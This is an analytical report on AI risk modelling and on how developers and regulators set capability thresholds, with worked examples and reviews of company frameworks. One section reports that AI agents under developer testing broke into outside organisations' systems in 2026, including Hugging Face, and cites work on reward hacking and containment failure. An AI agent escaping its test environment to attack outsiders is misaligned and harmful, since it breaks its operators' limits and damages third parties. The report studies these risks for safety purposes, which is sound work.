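Published models deal with only part of this problem. Like SaferAI, Anterola and colleagues estimate the probability of each step assuming the earlier ones succeeded, but they don't adjust it for the attacker's skill, and they ignore correlation between steps. Murray and colleagues keep the calculation manageable by avoiding steps whose outcome would send the attack down a different path, although real attackers do change course.

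SaferAI's cyber models also count each step of an attack as either a success or a failure. An intruder who gets in but leaves traces counts as successful, although the company is now more likely to catch him later. Some of the models give preparatory steps, such as researching victims, a 100% chance of success. AI can still improve the quality of that research, but the estimate includes this benefit only if experts remember to raise the later steps' chances of success.

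Dependence is likely when the estimates for several steps rest on the same test score or the same belief about attackers. A reviewer can check by asking an expert, for example, "If AI turned out to be twice as useful for writing malicious software as you expected, would you change your estimate for avoiding detection?" If the answer is yes, the two estimates aren't independent.

A Bayesian network can represent such links, but Jackson and colleagues warn that the additional values it needs may be too uncertain for the network to help. It is easier to calculate the threshold twice, once treating the factors as independent and once as fully correlated. If both calculations give the same capability level, there is no need to model the correlation in detail.

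### Missing scenarios

If a model covers only some of the ways AI could cause harm, its total is a lower bound on the risk, provided that the estimates for those scenarios aren't too high. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop thought many current methods may produce such lower bounds. A lower bound above the limit is a good reason to add safeguards. But developers want to know before release whether a system is safe, and a lower bound can't show that it is, even when it falls below the limit.

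SaferAI describes several gaps of this kind in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. Some exist because the paper's scenarios are narrow. For example, one model covers criminals who steal passwords through phishing and sell them, but the buyers in the model use the passwords only for ransomware.

If nobody has yet attempted an attack, the baseline number of attackers is zero, and multiplying it to account for AI still gives zero. The modeller instead has to guess how many people would try once AI made the attack possible. SaferAI gives the example of amateur hackers attacking the control systems of a uranium processing plant.

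There may also be attacks that nobody has thought of. *Dark Speculation* (2025), a proposal for combining scenario writing with loss estimates, notes that nobody can fully predict, before an AI system is released, how it will behave in a complex environment, partly because people find new uses for it.

Two teams can estimate how many scenarios are missing by listing them separately and comparing the lists. Suppose one team lists 20 scenarios and the other lists 15, with 10 on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's scenarios. If it also found about half of all scenarios, there are about 30 in total. The combined lists contain 25, so about five are missing. Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way. The estimate will be too low if the teams tend to think of the same scenarios, and it doesn't measure how dangerous the missing ones are.

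### AI agents that attacked outsiders during tests

The published misuse models do not cover breaches by AI agents that no criminal or hostile state is directing. Such breaches happened in 2026, when agents that developers were testing broke into the systems of outside organisations, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

SaferAI's nine models don't cover such cases. In all nine, people ranging from amateurs to state agencies use AI to help with an attack they have chosen. Anterola and colleagues also define misuse as AI helping a human to cause harm. Some of the estimates could carry over, because an agent that breaks into a company has to complete many of the same technical steps as a criminal. But the models leave out how an agent's attack begins. Suppose a developer runs 100,000 tests a year and 1 in 10,000 leads to an attack on an outsider. A misuse model would include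 none of the ten resulting attacks.

A risk model that claims to cover only misuse can leave out such attacks, but it would be a mistake to treat its result as the total risk of AI-related cyberattacks and derive the only capability threshold for hacking from it. Safeguards against misuse, such as refusing dangerous requests and checking customers' identities, don't contain an agent inside the developer's own test. Testing whether a system has reached the threshold can itself cause the harm, so isolation and monitoring have to be in place before the test begins.

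Researchers had discussed the general problem before the Hugging Face incident in July. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), a workshop paper from June, examines an AI coding agent that a developer uses internally. It argues that current risk management offers little help with how such agents interact with a developer's code, infrastructure and oversight. *Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure* (2026) later calculated probabilities for the July incident, but its inputs are assumed rather than fitted to data, so the probabilities apply only within that model.

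These cases suggest that reviewers can check any model of cyber risk by seeing whether each incident that happened after the modellers finished fits one of their scenarios. If several don't, the model's total risk estimate is probably well below the real risk.

### Attackers and defenders adapt

Most risk models describe one typical attack against fixed defences. Jackson and colleagues show in their paper on cyber thresholds that attackers' use of AI can change faster than modellers update their work. A criminal who used AI to extort 17 organisations in early 2025 still directed much of the operation himself. By November, Anthropic had reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group let AI carry out 80–90% of its tactical operations. A modeller relying on the first case would have capped the estimated number of attacks by the hours a person can work, and that cap would have been out of date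 within the year.

Criminals also change what they are trying to achieve. SaferAI mentions Clop, a ransomware group that used to both encrypt and steal victims' files but now increasingly only steals them. In the earlier ransomware example, an attempt succeeded only if the attackers encrypted the files, so the modeller would count many of Clop's successful attacks as failures.

SaferAI leaves new defences out of its models because it expects attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders do. That seems reasonable for a forecast of the coming year, but the models will overstate the risk if defenders catch up. A static model can also understate the risk if more criminals start using AI. If that doubled the risk at every capability level within a year, the threshold should move down by 0.3 levels where risk rises tenfold per level, and by a whole level where risk doubles per level.

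Modellers can keep the model simple and revise it often instead of adding these reactions to it. Workshop participants didn't agree on how often. Most thought that modellers should revise it in response to new evidence, such as a much more capable AI system, a new kind of attack or proof that an important assumption is false. They also doubted that the field has the resources to keep up. Somebody might not notice the new evidence, so it makes sense to set a maximum age for each estimate as well.

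An undated estimate is the clearest sign of this problem. Each important assumption should come with a date, a source and an observation that would overturn it. For example, a modeller who assumes that 100 groups carry out ransomware attacks could say in advance that they will revise the figure if police identify more than 130.

### Too few outcomes to compare with

AI risk models can't be checked against past catastrophes, the way insurers check flood models against flood records, because no AI catastrophe has happened and the models are meant to help prevent one. Several years without a disaster are also only weak evidence that the risk is low. If the yearly chance of an attack is 1 in 1,000, the probability of ten years without one is 99%. If the yearly chance is 1 in 100, that probability is still 90%. Ruling out a yearly risk of 1 in 100 with 95% confidence would take about 300 years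 without an attack.

Jackson and colleagues discuss partial substitutes for this kind of validation. One is sensitivity analysis, changing the inputs to see how much the result changes. If a large change in an input barely affects the result, an error in that input matters little. A modeller can also check whether the same factors matter most when different experts supply the estimates. But a model can pass these tests and still be wrong, because they don't compare it with anything outside the model.

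Uplift studies can test a single step of a risk model. Jackson and colleagues suggest comparing a study's result with the model's estimate before using the result to update the model. This comparison can show that expectations were too high. In Active Site's laboratory trial, forecasters expected AI to more than double novices' success rate, but the trial found no improvement.

Expert review is a weaker check. Murray and colleagues falsified three values to test their review process. After one reviewer caught all three, they concluded that the process works. Three values are too few to support much confidence, since a reviewer who misses six in ten such errors would still catch all three about 6% of the time. SaferAI also warns that reviewers who receive a finished model may stick too closely to its values. It suggests a more expensive alternative in which several experts each build their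 own model and then try to agree.

Near misses can provide evidence about rare attacks, and Koessler and colleagues recommend collecting data on them. In the worked example of biological attacks without AI, about one attempt every five years should get as far as obtaining the materials (2 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.2 a year). If police found three such groups in five years, the estimates for the early steps would look too low, though there would be about an 8% chance of three or more even if the estimates were right. The true number would probably be higher, since police don't find every group. Near misses at this stage reveal little about production and release, which hardly anyone reaches.

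There is far more data on cybercrime, but estimates of total losses differ so much that it is hard to know which to compare a model with. Anterola and colleagues cite about $16.6 billion in losses reported to the US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) in 2024, from about 860,000 complaints. They also use a worldwide estimate of $500 billion a year, 30 times as much, which includes unreported losses, the cost of responding to attacks and spending on defence.

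Changes in reported losses over time are a better test. If victims report the same share of their losses each year, a fourfold rise in ransomware damage, like the one in the earlier example, should show up in the reported figures even if most losses go unreported. Smaller changes are hard to detect, and even the $68 billion that Anterola and colleagues expect from public access to Claude Mythos Preview is about 14% of their worldwide total. Past losses can't validate the estimates for catastrophes much larger than any attack so far.

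Finally, several teams can model the same scenario separately. Similar results reached in different ways offer some reassurance, while differences show which assumptions matter most. Jackson and colleagues suggest that agreement about which safeguards work best may matter more for decisions than accurate estimates of total risk. This is true when choosing between safeguards, but agreement on their ranking isn't enough to set a capability threshold, which depends on the size of the risk.

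### The incentive to estimate low

A developer can keep its risk estimate below a limit by making only small changes to its assumptions. If it lowers each of five factors that are multiplied together by 20%, none of the changes will look unreasonable, but the estimated risk will fall by about two thirds (0.8<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.33). Koessler and colleagues point out that using risk estimates only to set capability thresholds makes the incentive to estimate low less direct but doesn't remove it, because developers can still see how an estimate will affect later releases.

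Outsiders should be suspicious if every uncertain assumption favours release, if the developer changed its assumptions after seeing the test results, or if the estimate ends up just below the risk threshold. Honest revisions should raise the risk estimate about as often as they lower it. Reviewers can check this only if the developer keeps earlier versions of the estimate.

Koessler and colleagues propose adding assessors who have diverse backgrounds and come from outside the company. Adding them helps less if the company chooses and pays them. Workshop participants thought that no organisation should both sell services to a developer and audit its models. Jackson and colleagues suggest research on assigning evaluators at random. Some participants wanted developers to build the basic risk models and outsiders to challenge them with independent information.

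Another proposal is to have different people estimate different steps. For a biological attack, one assessor might estimate only how AI affects the acquisition of materials, and another only how it affects release. Neither would know which estimate would keep the total risk below the limit, so it would be harder to aim for one.

Using a different person for each step makes it harder to account for dependence between steps. SaferAI's simulation preserves each expert's view of how the factors are related, which is impossible if each expert assesses only one step. Assessors of later steps should at least be told how skilled and well equipped the attackers who reach those steps would be. Someone also has to test the combined result for correlation between steps.

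Regulators could also make their own estimates. Koessler and colleagues note that companies know more about what their systems can do and how people use them, while governments have intelligence about attackers and society's weak points. A regulator may therefore be better at estimating the number of attackers, and a company at estimating the system's capabilities. Comparing their estimates factor by factor, rather than only comparing the totals, would show where they disagree.

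Governments also have reasons to prefer low estimates, especially if they want their country's AI industry to succeed. Workshop participants cited the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change as a warning, because its need for consensus has exposed it to pressure from governments that favour low estimates of climate risk. A regulator's estimate therefore needs outside scrutiny as much as a company's does.

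### Questions to ask about a risk model

1. Does the capability threshold stay at the same level when all the factors are at their low values, and when they are all at their high values?
2. Did the modellers assume that the steps are independent, and how much does the result change without that assumption?
3. Which scenarios are missing, including those without a human attacker and those that could happen before release?
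4. How old is the evidence for each important factor, and what would make the modellers change their estimate?
5. Which estimates has anyone compared with a trial, near misses or recorded losses?
6. Who chose and paid the assessors, and had they seen the AI system's test results?
7. Can an outsider repeat the calculation with different values?

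## Setting thresholds when the risk estimate cannot be trusted

A risk model can fail several of these checks and still be the best one available. The developer or regulator then has to choose a capability level at which safeguards begin, even though the estimates span orders of magnitude.

### Informing without determining

Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform capability thresholds, but not determine them, while risk estimates are unreliable. A developer would work out the capability level at which the estimated risk exceeds the limit, then weigh that level alongside other considerations, including expert judgment and principles of safe design, such as using several layers of protection and dividing power among decision-makers.

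The developer may keep a capability threshold that its own risk estimates suggest is too high. Koessler and colleagues accept this when the capability brings substantial benefits or when the developer has good reason to think the estimates are unreliable.

They also suggest ways to use a risk limit without letting it decide a release. If a system exceeds the limit, the developer could have to notify its board or the regulator, who might have a veto or have to give permission. The developer could also have to run further in-depth tests, possibly by outsiders. The same steps would suit a developer that wants to keep a capability threshold despite an adverse risk estimate.

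The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) draws a similar distinction. It calls its approach "risk-informed", meaning that it considers risk estimates together with other engineering insights. A "risk-based" approach would use the estimates alone. The NRC's other considerations, such as safety margins, mostly make its decisions stricter, whereas a developer following Koessler and colleagues could also cite benefits as a reason to be laxer.

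### Room for motivated reasoning

One objection to letting developers set aside unreliable estimates is that they will always have an excuse to ignore a bad result. Every current estimate is unreliable, so a developer can reject any that is inconvenient and accept equally unreliable ones that favour release. Fixing a limit in advance was meant to stop companies from deciding afterwards that a risk is acceptable, and the freedom to set estimates aside weakens that protection.

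Making the estimate binding wouldn't solve the problem, because the developer would then have more reason to lower it. Koessler and colleagues warn that companies can use the uncertainty to get the result they want with "an added veneer of plausibility". Outsiders can see when a company overrides a published estimate, but they may never notice that it lowered five assumed values by 20% each. Discretion therefore seems less dangerous, provided that the developer has to publish both the estimate and its reasons for departing from it.

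Making the discretion one-sided would be safer still. A developer could make a capability threshold stricter for any reason, but would need the regulator's permission to keep one that appears too lax given its estimates. The developer would have to name the assumption it thinks is wrong and recalculate the threshold with a value it is willing to defend. If it rejected the whole model as unreliable, it would also have to stop citing that model's favourable results. Approval by the company's board is a weaker check, because the board shares the company's interest in releasing the system.

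### Conservative estimates

Analysts can also rely on the estimate but assume that it is too low. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) notes that they can use the upper end of an uncertain range to be cautious, or the lower end to avoid unnecessary regulation. Raman and colleagues favour highly conservative thresholds. For models that anyone will be able to download, they suggest setting the capability threshold well below the level of a human expert, perhaps halfway to it.

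The price of caution is false alarms, and the right number of them depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose that missing a real danger is L times as costly as adding safeguards nobody needed. Safeguards are then worthwhile when the chance that the risk exceeds the limit is greater than:

1 ÷ (1 + L)

A rule that uses the 90th percentile requires safeguards once there is a 10% chance that the true risk exceeds the risk threshold. This makes sense if a missed danger is nine times as bad as a false alarm. Nine out of ten alarms at that point will be false. Using the median treats the two mistakes as equally bad, which is hard to defend when a missed danger means an epidemic and a false alarm means a delayed product. If a missed danger were 99 times as bad, the regulator should use the 99th percentile, but experts know least about that part of the range.

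Analysts should apply this caution only once. Suppose a modeller multiplies five independent factors, each uncertain by a factor of two, and uses the 90th percentile of each. The result is about 85 times the central estimate, but the 90th percentile of the product is only about seven times that estimate. The NRC avoids this compounding by asking for risk assessments that are "as realistic as practicable" and accounting for uncertainty when it applies its safety goals. AI regulators could likewise use realistic inputs and a cautious decision rule.

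A developer could also base its threshold on the worst plausible scenario. This requires no probabilities, but somebody can always imagine a worse scenario. Homeland Security Newswire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* warns that once extinction enters a risk calculation, almost any cost of preventing it seems tolerable. The worst scenario is more useful as a check. If even the worst scenario that specialists find credible stays below the limit, the developer doesn't need a precise estimate.

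### Several models

If several teams have modelled the same risk, the combined estimate depends on the kind of average. Suppose three models give estimates of 3, 20 and 300 extra deaths a year from an AI system, and the limit is 100. The ordinary average is 108, which exceeds the limit. The median is 20 and the geometric mean (the cube root of the three numbers multiplied together) is 26, both below it.

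For a limit on expected deaths, the ordinary average is correct if each model is equally likely to be right, since a one in three chance of 300 deaths alone adds 100 expected deaths. But one badly built model can then determine the outcome. Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, argues that "means are misleading" when uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude, and prefers to show the whole distribution. Before averaging, the teams should find out which assumption explains the difference between the estimates of 3 and 300. If it is the number of attackers, for example, police or intelligence data might show that one of the models is wrong.

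Rankings of scenarios are usually more reliable than the numbers behind them. If a modeller overestimates the number of criminals tenfold in every scenario, every total is ten times too high but the order stays the same. Touzet and colleagues also value numbers for comparing scenarios and finding the steps where AI adds most to the risk, even when nobody can model the risk exactly.

A ranking can't show where the limit lies, but it can help if one system's effects are known. For example, if criminals have used a system freely for two years without any noticeable rise in fraud, less capable systems probably don't need new safeguards against fraud either. This wouldn't work for epidemics, because two years without one would be likely even if the system had greatly increased the risk.

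### Order-of-magnitude bands

A regulator who trusts a risk estimate only to within a factor of ten can still sort AI systems into three groups. Systems whose highest plausible risk is below the limit need no new safeguards, and those whose lowest plausible risk is above it need full safeguards. The third group contains the systems whose range of plausible risk includes the limit.

Raman and colleagues recommend more research with a larger sample when a range overlaps the limit. This helps if the range is wide because a trial had too few participants, but not if experts disagree about what success in a hacking exercise means for real attacks, as they did in SaferAI's pilot study.

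The middle group therefore needs a default rule. Without one, developers can keep releasing systems indefinitely while saying they are gathering more information. A sensible default would require developers to adopt cheap safeguards immediately, and expensive ones if they can't show by a fixed date that the risk is below the limit.

### Thresholds based on plausible severe harm

A developer can leave out likelihood and require safeguards for any capability that could plausibly cause severe harm. Raman and colleagues point out that capability thresholds avoid the compounding uncertainties of likelihood estimates but still account for severity.

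The Frontier Model Forum sees promise in a variant called outcome-based thresholds. The developer lists intolerable outcomes and the ways people might use AI to bring them about, then tests whether its system could "uniquely enable" any of them. A system that gave the same dangerous help as a competitor's wouldn't meet that condition, so the test is laxer than it sounds.

Anterola and colleagues go further for AI that automates AI research, which could worsen many risks at once and so has no single pathway to model. They would measure the trend in AI progress and set the threshold at the point where a new system breaks that trend. This avoids guesses about harm, but steady progress would never trigger the threshold, even if it was already dangerously fast.

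Critics, including Koessler and colleagues, think that thresholds based on possibility are too strict. Homeland Security Newswire points out that we can learn little about an outcome's probability from its severity. It gives the example of the physicists who asked in 1942 whether an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They calculated that the air would lose energy faster than the reactions could release it, and went ahead with the test three years later.

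Nobody can do such a calculation for AI misuse, because no law of physics limits what attackers will try. But modellers can sometimes find an upper bound, as in the earlier example where only 1% of would-be attackers could obtain a necessary material.

These thresholds can also be arbitrary. One assessor may call a 1 in 1,000 chance plausible and another may say the same of 1 in a million, with both judging likelihood without stating it. In their paper on cyber thresholds, Jackson and colleagues want thresholds that people can test, "rooted in measurable probabilities and connected to harms". Where nobody can supply the probabilities, assessors can at least require a complete pathway to harm, including attackers who could obtain the system and everything else they would need. This would exclude far-fetched scenarios without requiring a numerical estimate.

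The plausibility of a harm is a reasonable basis for a threshold when the harm would be irreversible and the safeguards impose little burden, but a poor basis for withholding a useful system for years.

### Outright prohibitions

Some harms may be so bad that nobody should weigh their likelihood. In their list of open problems, Jackson and colleagues cite chemical weapons, biological weapons and anti-personnel landmines, which international agreements prohibit instead of trying to manage their risks. An equivalent rule for AI might forbid publishing a model that can guide a novice through every step of making a pandemic virus.

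A company can't get round a prohibition by producing a low risk estimate. But a prohibited AI capability is harder to recognise than a prohibited weapon such as a landmine, because the same capability may serve both vaccine research and weapons. A prohibition therefore removes the need for a risk estimate, but someone still has to set a capability threshold by specifying which test results show that a model falls under the prohibition.

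Raman and colleagues propose narrower bans on particular uses, such as medical or lending decisions, where the risk estimates are highly uncertain. Hospitals and banks would probably comply, but criminals wouldn't, so such bans do little against misuse. Prohibitions aimed at misuse make most sense for steps that a developer controls and can't reverse, above all publishing a model's weights.

### The dispute over false precision

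Some sceptics think using numerical risk estimates is worse than using none. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that a probability can rest on a record of similar events, a reliable theory, or someone's judgment. Extinction caused by AI has no such record or theory, so only judgment is left. In a forecasting tournament in late 2022, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it at less than a hundredth of that.

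Forecasters' track records can't show whose estimates of rare risks are right. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. With a common scoring method, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the other forecaster was better. Someone could therefore exaggerate rare risks a thousandfold without anyone finding out. Averaging many forecasts doesn't help if the forecasters share a bias.

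This is a strong argument against using a bare probability of extinction to set a capability threshold. It is weaker against a risk model of fraud or ransomware, because those crimes have a long record. Biological attacks are in between, because there are few past cases but researchers can test several of the steps in a laboratory. Loss of control is closest to the situation Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

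Other sceptics are in effect asking for better models. Two writers in the Breakthrough Journal, who doubt most predictions of AI doom, want people to examine the pathways, assumptions and mathematics behind "seemingly precise" claims about catastrophe. People can do that with a published risk model, but not with a company's unexplained decision that a capability is safe enough.

The Frontier Model Forum regards risk thresholds as a promising basis for decisions "if and when robust estimation methods are available", and prefers capability thresholds until then. Koessler and colleagues reply that companies already accept some risk whenever they release a system. For example, a company might be accepting a 0.01% increase in the chance that someone acquires a biological weapon, whether or not it has calculated the figure. A capability threshold chosen by intuition also implies a view of how much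 risk is acceptable, but outsiders can't check that view.

This reply shows that waiting for better methods is also a choice about risk, but not that a particular number improves the choice. If the plausible range runs from 1 in a million to 1 in 100, publishing a figure of 1 in 10,000 would hide how wide the range is, which is the most important fact. The developer should publish the range and show how far the capability threshold moves across it. Touzet and colleagues favour numerical estimates, but they don't claim that these are more accurate than other methods, and consider them only as valid as the assumptions behind them.

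Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. A commenter on their essay replied that policies should also do good if the risk is high. Cheap safeguards, such as protecting a model against theft, easily meet the first condition but may not meet the second. Narayanan and Kapoor's approach therefore works for the lower capability threshold, where cheap safeguards begin, but it doesn't show when a developer should restrict access or withhold a system.

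### When the choice matters

The decision rule's effect on the capability threshold depends on how steeply risk rises with capability. Suppose analysts see a 10% chance that the risk is more than ten times their median estimate and a 10% chance that it is less than a tenth of it. If the distribution is lognormal, the mean is about five times the median. The table compares the thresholds that four rules would produce.

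| Safeguards begin when the limit is reached by | Threshold if risk rises tenfold per level | Threshold if risk doubles per level | Chance that the risk exceeds the limit at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 1 level above the median rule | 3.3 levels above | 90% |
| Median | – | – | 50% |
| Mean | 0.7 levels below | 2.3 levels below | 18% |
| 90th percentile | 1 level below | 3.3 levels below | 10% |

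If systems gain one level a year and risk rises tenfold per level, the strictest rule requires safeguards only a year earlier than the median rule. Starting a year too late would let the risk reach ten times the limit. The strictest rule is therefore the better choice here unless the safeguards are extremely expensive.

If risk only doubles with each level, the strictest rule brings safeguards forward by more than three years, and they may be unnecessary for all of that time. But delaying safeguards by a year is also less dangerous than in the steep case, because it only doubles the risk. A developer can start with cheap safeguards at the strict threshold and use the time to improve the estimate before adding expensive ones. The middle group of systems, whose risk could be on either side of the limit, covers almost seven levels here, but only two in the steep case.

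The choice of rule doesn't matter when every rule puts a system on the same side of the limit. Anterola and colleagues make firm claims only about one such case, unrestricted public access to Claude Mythos Preview. They make no firm claim about restricting access to vetted customers, because that result depends on which estimates they use.

### What would justify letting estimates decide

Koessler and colleagues would rely more on risk thresholds as risk estimates improve. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) predicts that better measurement will reduce the need for large safety margins. Neither source specifies how good an estimate has to be before it can determine a capability threshold, and nor does the Frontier Model Forum.

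One possible standard is that separate teams using different data should set capability thresholds no more than one level apart. If risk rises tenfold per level, their risk estimates would have to agree within a factor of ten, but if it only doubles, they would have to agree within a factor of two. Estimates with the same margin of error could therefore be good enough to set one threshold but not another.

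The teams should also have a record of correct predictions about the steps in their models, such as the result of the next uplift study or next year's number of ransomware attacks. For example, a team could give 90% ranges for 20 separate quantities and pass if at least 16 of the results fall inside. A team whose ranges contain the truth 90% of the time would pass about 96% of the time, while one whose ranges contain it only 60% of the time would pass about 5% of the time. Twenty predictions are enough, rather than the hundred million in Narayanan and Kapoor's example, because the outcomes aren't rare. The test can't validate the estimated total risk of a catastrophe that has never happened.

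Cybercrime is the area most likely to meet these conditions first. Anterola and colleagues want to replace their own guesses with data from victim surveys, insurance claims and ransomware records, and with audits of safeguards. They think the incident reports that new laws require could become a valuable source.

High risk estimates could also become binding before low ones do. If the estimated risk is far above the limit even on assumptions that favour the developer, that is already a good enough reason to require safeguards. A low estimate shouldn't be enough to permit a release without them, because the risk model may have left out an important scenario.

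## How developers and laws set capability thresholds now

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta have all published capability thresholds based on risk models, which describe how AI could cause severe harm. These models mostly lack numbers. None of the companies states what likelihood of such harm it would consider unacceptable, so the thresholds don't follow from a risk limit.

### How four developers choose their thresholds

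OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI chose areas where the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, impossible to cause in the same way with older tools, and either sudden or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI sets two thresholds for each area. In OpenAI's summary, a system at the High level could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and a system at the Critical level could introduce new ones.

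Google DeepMind looks for foreseeable paths to severe harm and sets a threshold at the minimum capability a system would need to follow each path. In its 2025 framework, Meta started with outcomes it considered catastrophic, described threat scenarios that would produce each one, and then identified the "enabling capabilities" an AI system would need. Setting capability thresholds from risk thresholds follows a similar order, but Meta did not specify an acceptable likelihood for each outcome.

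Anthropic's thresholds are in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July. They cover AI systems that could:

- help people with basic technical training to make and use known kinds of chemical or biological weapons;
- replace the rare specialists needed to develop new weapons of this kind, with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19;
- plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely;
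- automate or dramatically accelerate research in fields such as AI itself.

Anthropic's threshold for new weapons includes much of what a modeller would want in a risk scenario. It describes a team with millions of dollars and support from people with recent doctorates. The specialists the team lacks number in the hundreds worldwide, and the baseline is a world whose best AI models are those of 2023. The policy doesn't estimate how many such teams exist or how many would try to make these weapons, so nobody can calculate a risk from it.

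OpenAI also uses a fixed baseline for biological weapons, comparing its systems with the tools available in 2021.

Thresholds for cybersecurity, for example, differ widely in form. The table gives shortened versions of the wording that Jackson and colleagues collected for their paper on cyber thresholds. It also includes Magic, a smaller developer, because its threshold contains a number.

| Developer | AI capability that reaches the threshold |
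|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits useful software flaws automatically |
| OpenAI, Critical | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general instruction |
| Google DeepMind | Gives enough help with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" |
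| Meta | Automates a whole attack on a fully updated company network, for much less than criminals charge or in a short time |
| Magic | Cuts an expert attacker's cost of finding new flaws or breaking critical infrastructure at least tenfold |

Google DeepMind's threshold is the only one in the table that mentions expected harm. It doesn't specify how much, and testers can't observe expected harm in an AI system, so it is closer to an incomplete risk threshold than to a capability threshold.

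Magic's tenfold reduction would be easier to use in a risk model, though the added harm would still depend on how many expert attackers there are and how often they succeed.

Meta's outcomes are specific, but its enabling capabilities may be much easier to reach than the outcomes themselves. For automated attacks on companies, the enabling capability is reliably solving complex "capture the flag" exercises at a professional level. The best systems now solve nearly all the exercises in Cybench, but that doesn't show they could take over a well-defended company.

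Anthropic's current policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, though an earlier version described worrying cyber capabilities. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, finds the omission odd. He understands the argument that cyberattacks alone may not be catastrophic enough, but thinks Anthropic has to deal with them in practice.

### How they match safeguards to thresholds

Meta's 2025 framework had the simplest rule. If a system would significantly help someone carry out a threat scenario, Meta would not release it. If the system would uniquely enable the scenario and Meta could not reduce the risk, Meta would stop developing it.

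Google DeepMind recommends a level of protection against theft for each threshold. Before releasing a system that has reached a threshold, it reviews a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a particular use). The safety case has to show that the risk has been reduced to a manageable level, which Google DeepMind does not express as a number.

According to the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI requires protection against theft when a model reaches the High level in biology, cybersecurity or self-improvement. For biology and cybersecurity, it also requires protection against misuse if the model is released publicly. OpenAI had not yet specified its responses to the Critical level when it published the framework in April 2025.

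### Anthropic's 2026 rewrite

Anthropic used to make the strongest commitments. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed it not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep risks "below acceptable levels". According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the original policy also committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability.

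In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this with a list of safeguards it plans to have whatever other companies do and a list of stricter safeguards it recommends to the whole industry. It can't commit to following the stricter list if other developers don't, because a careful developer that pauses may leave the lead to careless ones. The policy defines a "highly capable" model as one that has reached the threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic still promises to delay development if it has clear evidence that it is well ahead in building such a model, or strong evidence that every competitor with one can make a strong case for safety. Since April, the policy has also stated that Anthropic may pause in other circumstances.

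The collective problem is real, but under the new arrangement, reaching a capability threshold no longer guarantees the safeguards that Anthropic itself thinks are needed at that threshold. One careless competitor is enough to keep the second promise from applying. Using competitors as the baseline for marginal risk has the same weakness.

The policy partly guards against this. Anthropic must report the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards, even when its marginal contribution is small. If the comparison with competitors plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board, must approve the risk report. Otherwise the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide whether the assessment is adequate.

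Anthropic also stopped listing the exact controls for future capability levels, a practice it had found too rigid. It now recommends that a developer make "a strong argument" that catastrophic harm won't become significantly more likely. This allows for better safeguards than anyone can specify today, but people may disagree about what counts as "significantly". In the earlier worked example, level A raised expected deaths from biological attacks by half and level B quadrupled them. Someone who considers a 50% rise significant would require the argument at A, while someone who considers only a quadrupling significant would wait until B.

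The policy also no longer has a fixed safety margin. Anthropic once required a sixfold buffer in "effective compute", which combines computing power with improvements in how efficiently developers use it. It dropped the number in October 2024 because the science of testing couldn't support a precise margin. Anthropic acknowledged in its review of its first year under the policy that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish the buffer. That was a fair reason to doubt the sixfold figure, but a developer has a greater need for a cautious default when it can't calculate a margin.

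### Thresholds that keep moving

Anthropic revised the wording of at least one threshold in April, May and July 2026. Automated AI research has been the hardest threshold to define. A system now reaches it if the system could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is plausibly a substantial cause.

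Doubling the speed means fitting two years of progress into one. If computing power and efficiency each normally triple in a year, effective compute grows ninefold, and at double speed it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9). Anthropic compares the current speed both with the speed it would expect without significant help from AI and with the fastest sustained progress before AI contributed significantly.

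The July revision settled that Anthropic would not consider the threshold reached if AI greatly sped up research while other causes slowed it down, keeping overall progress constant. Anthropic wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and here the trend might simply continue. But progress would depend on AI systems, and it could accelerate suddenly if the other causes disappeared. A threshold for the share of research that AI systems do would give earlier warning. Anthropic suggests that it may be sensible to have earlier thresholds that are easier to measure and require less demanding safeguards.

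thezvi no longer takes such thresholds literally. If a system crosses one in a way that seems harmless, he expects the developer to change the wording or find another way to ignore it. If a system is obviously dangerous but misses the threshold on a technicality, he expects the developer to act anyway. He credits both Anthropic and OpenAI with mostly good release decisions so far, but wants a much higher bar for loosening a rule when a decision is pending. Good decisions so far are some reassurance, but a threshold adds little to the company's own judgment if the company rewrites it when the two disagree.

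### Does likelihood enter?

Koessler and colleagues observed in 2024 that developers seemed to neglect how likely a harm was. This is still largely true of how developers define thresholds. OpenAI requires a harm to be plausible but doesn't ask how likely it is. Anthropic defines its thresholds by what systems could do, as Meta did.

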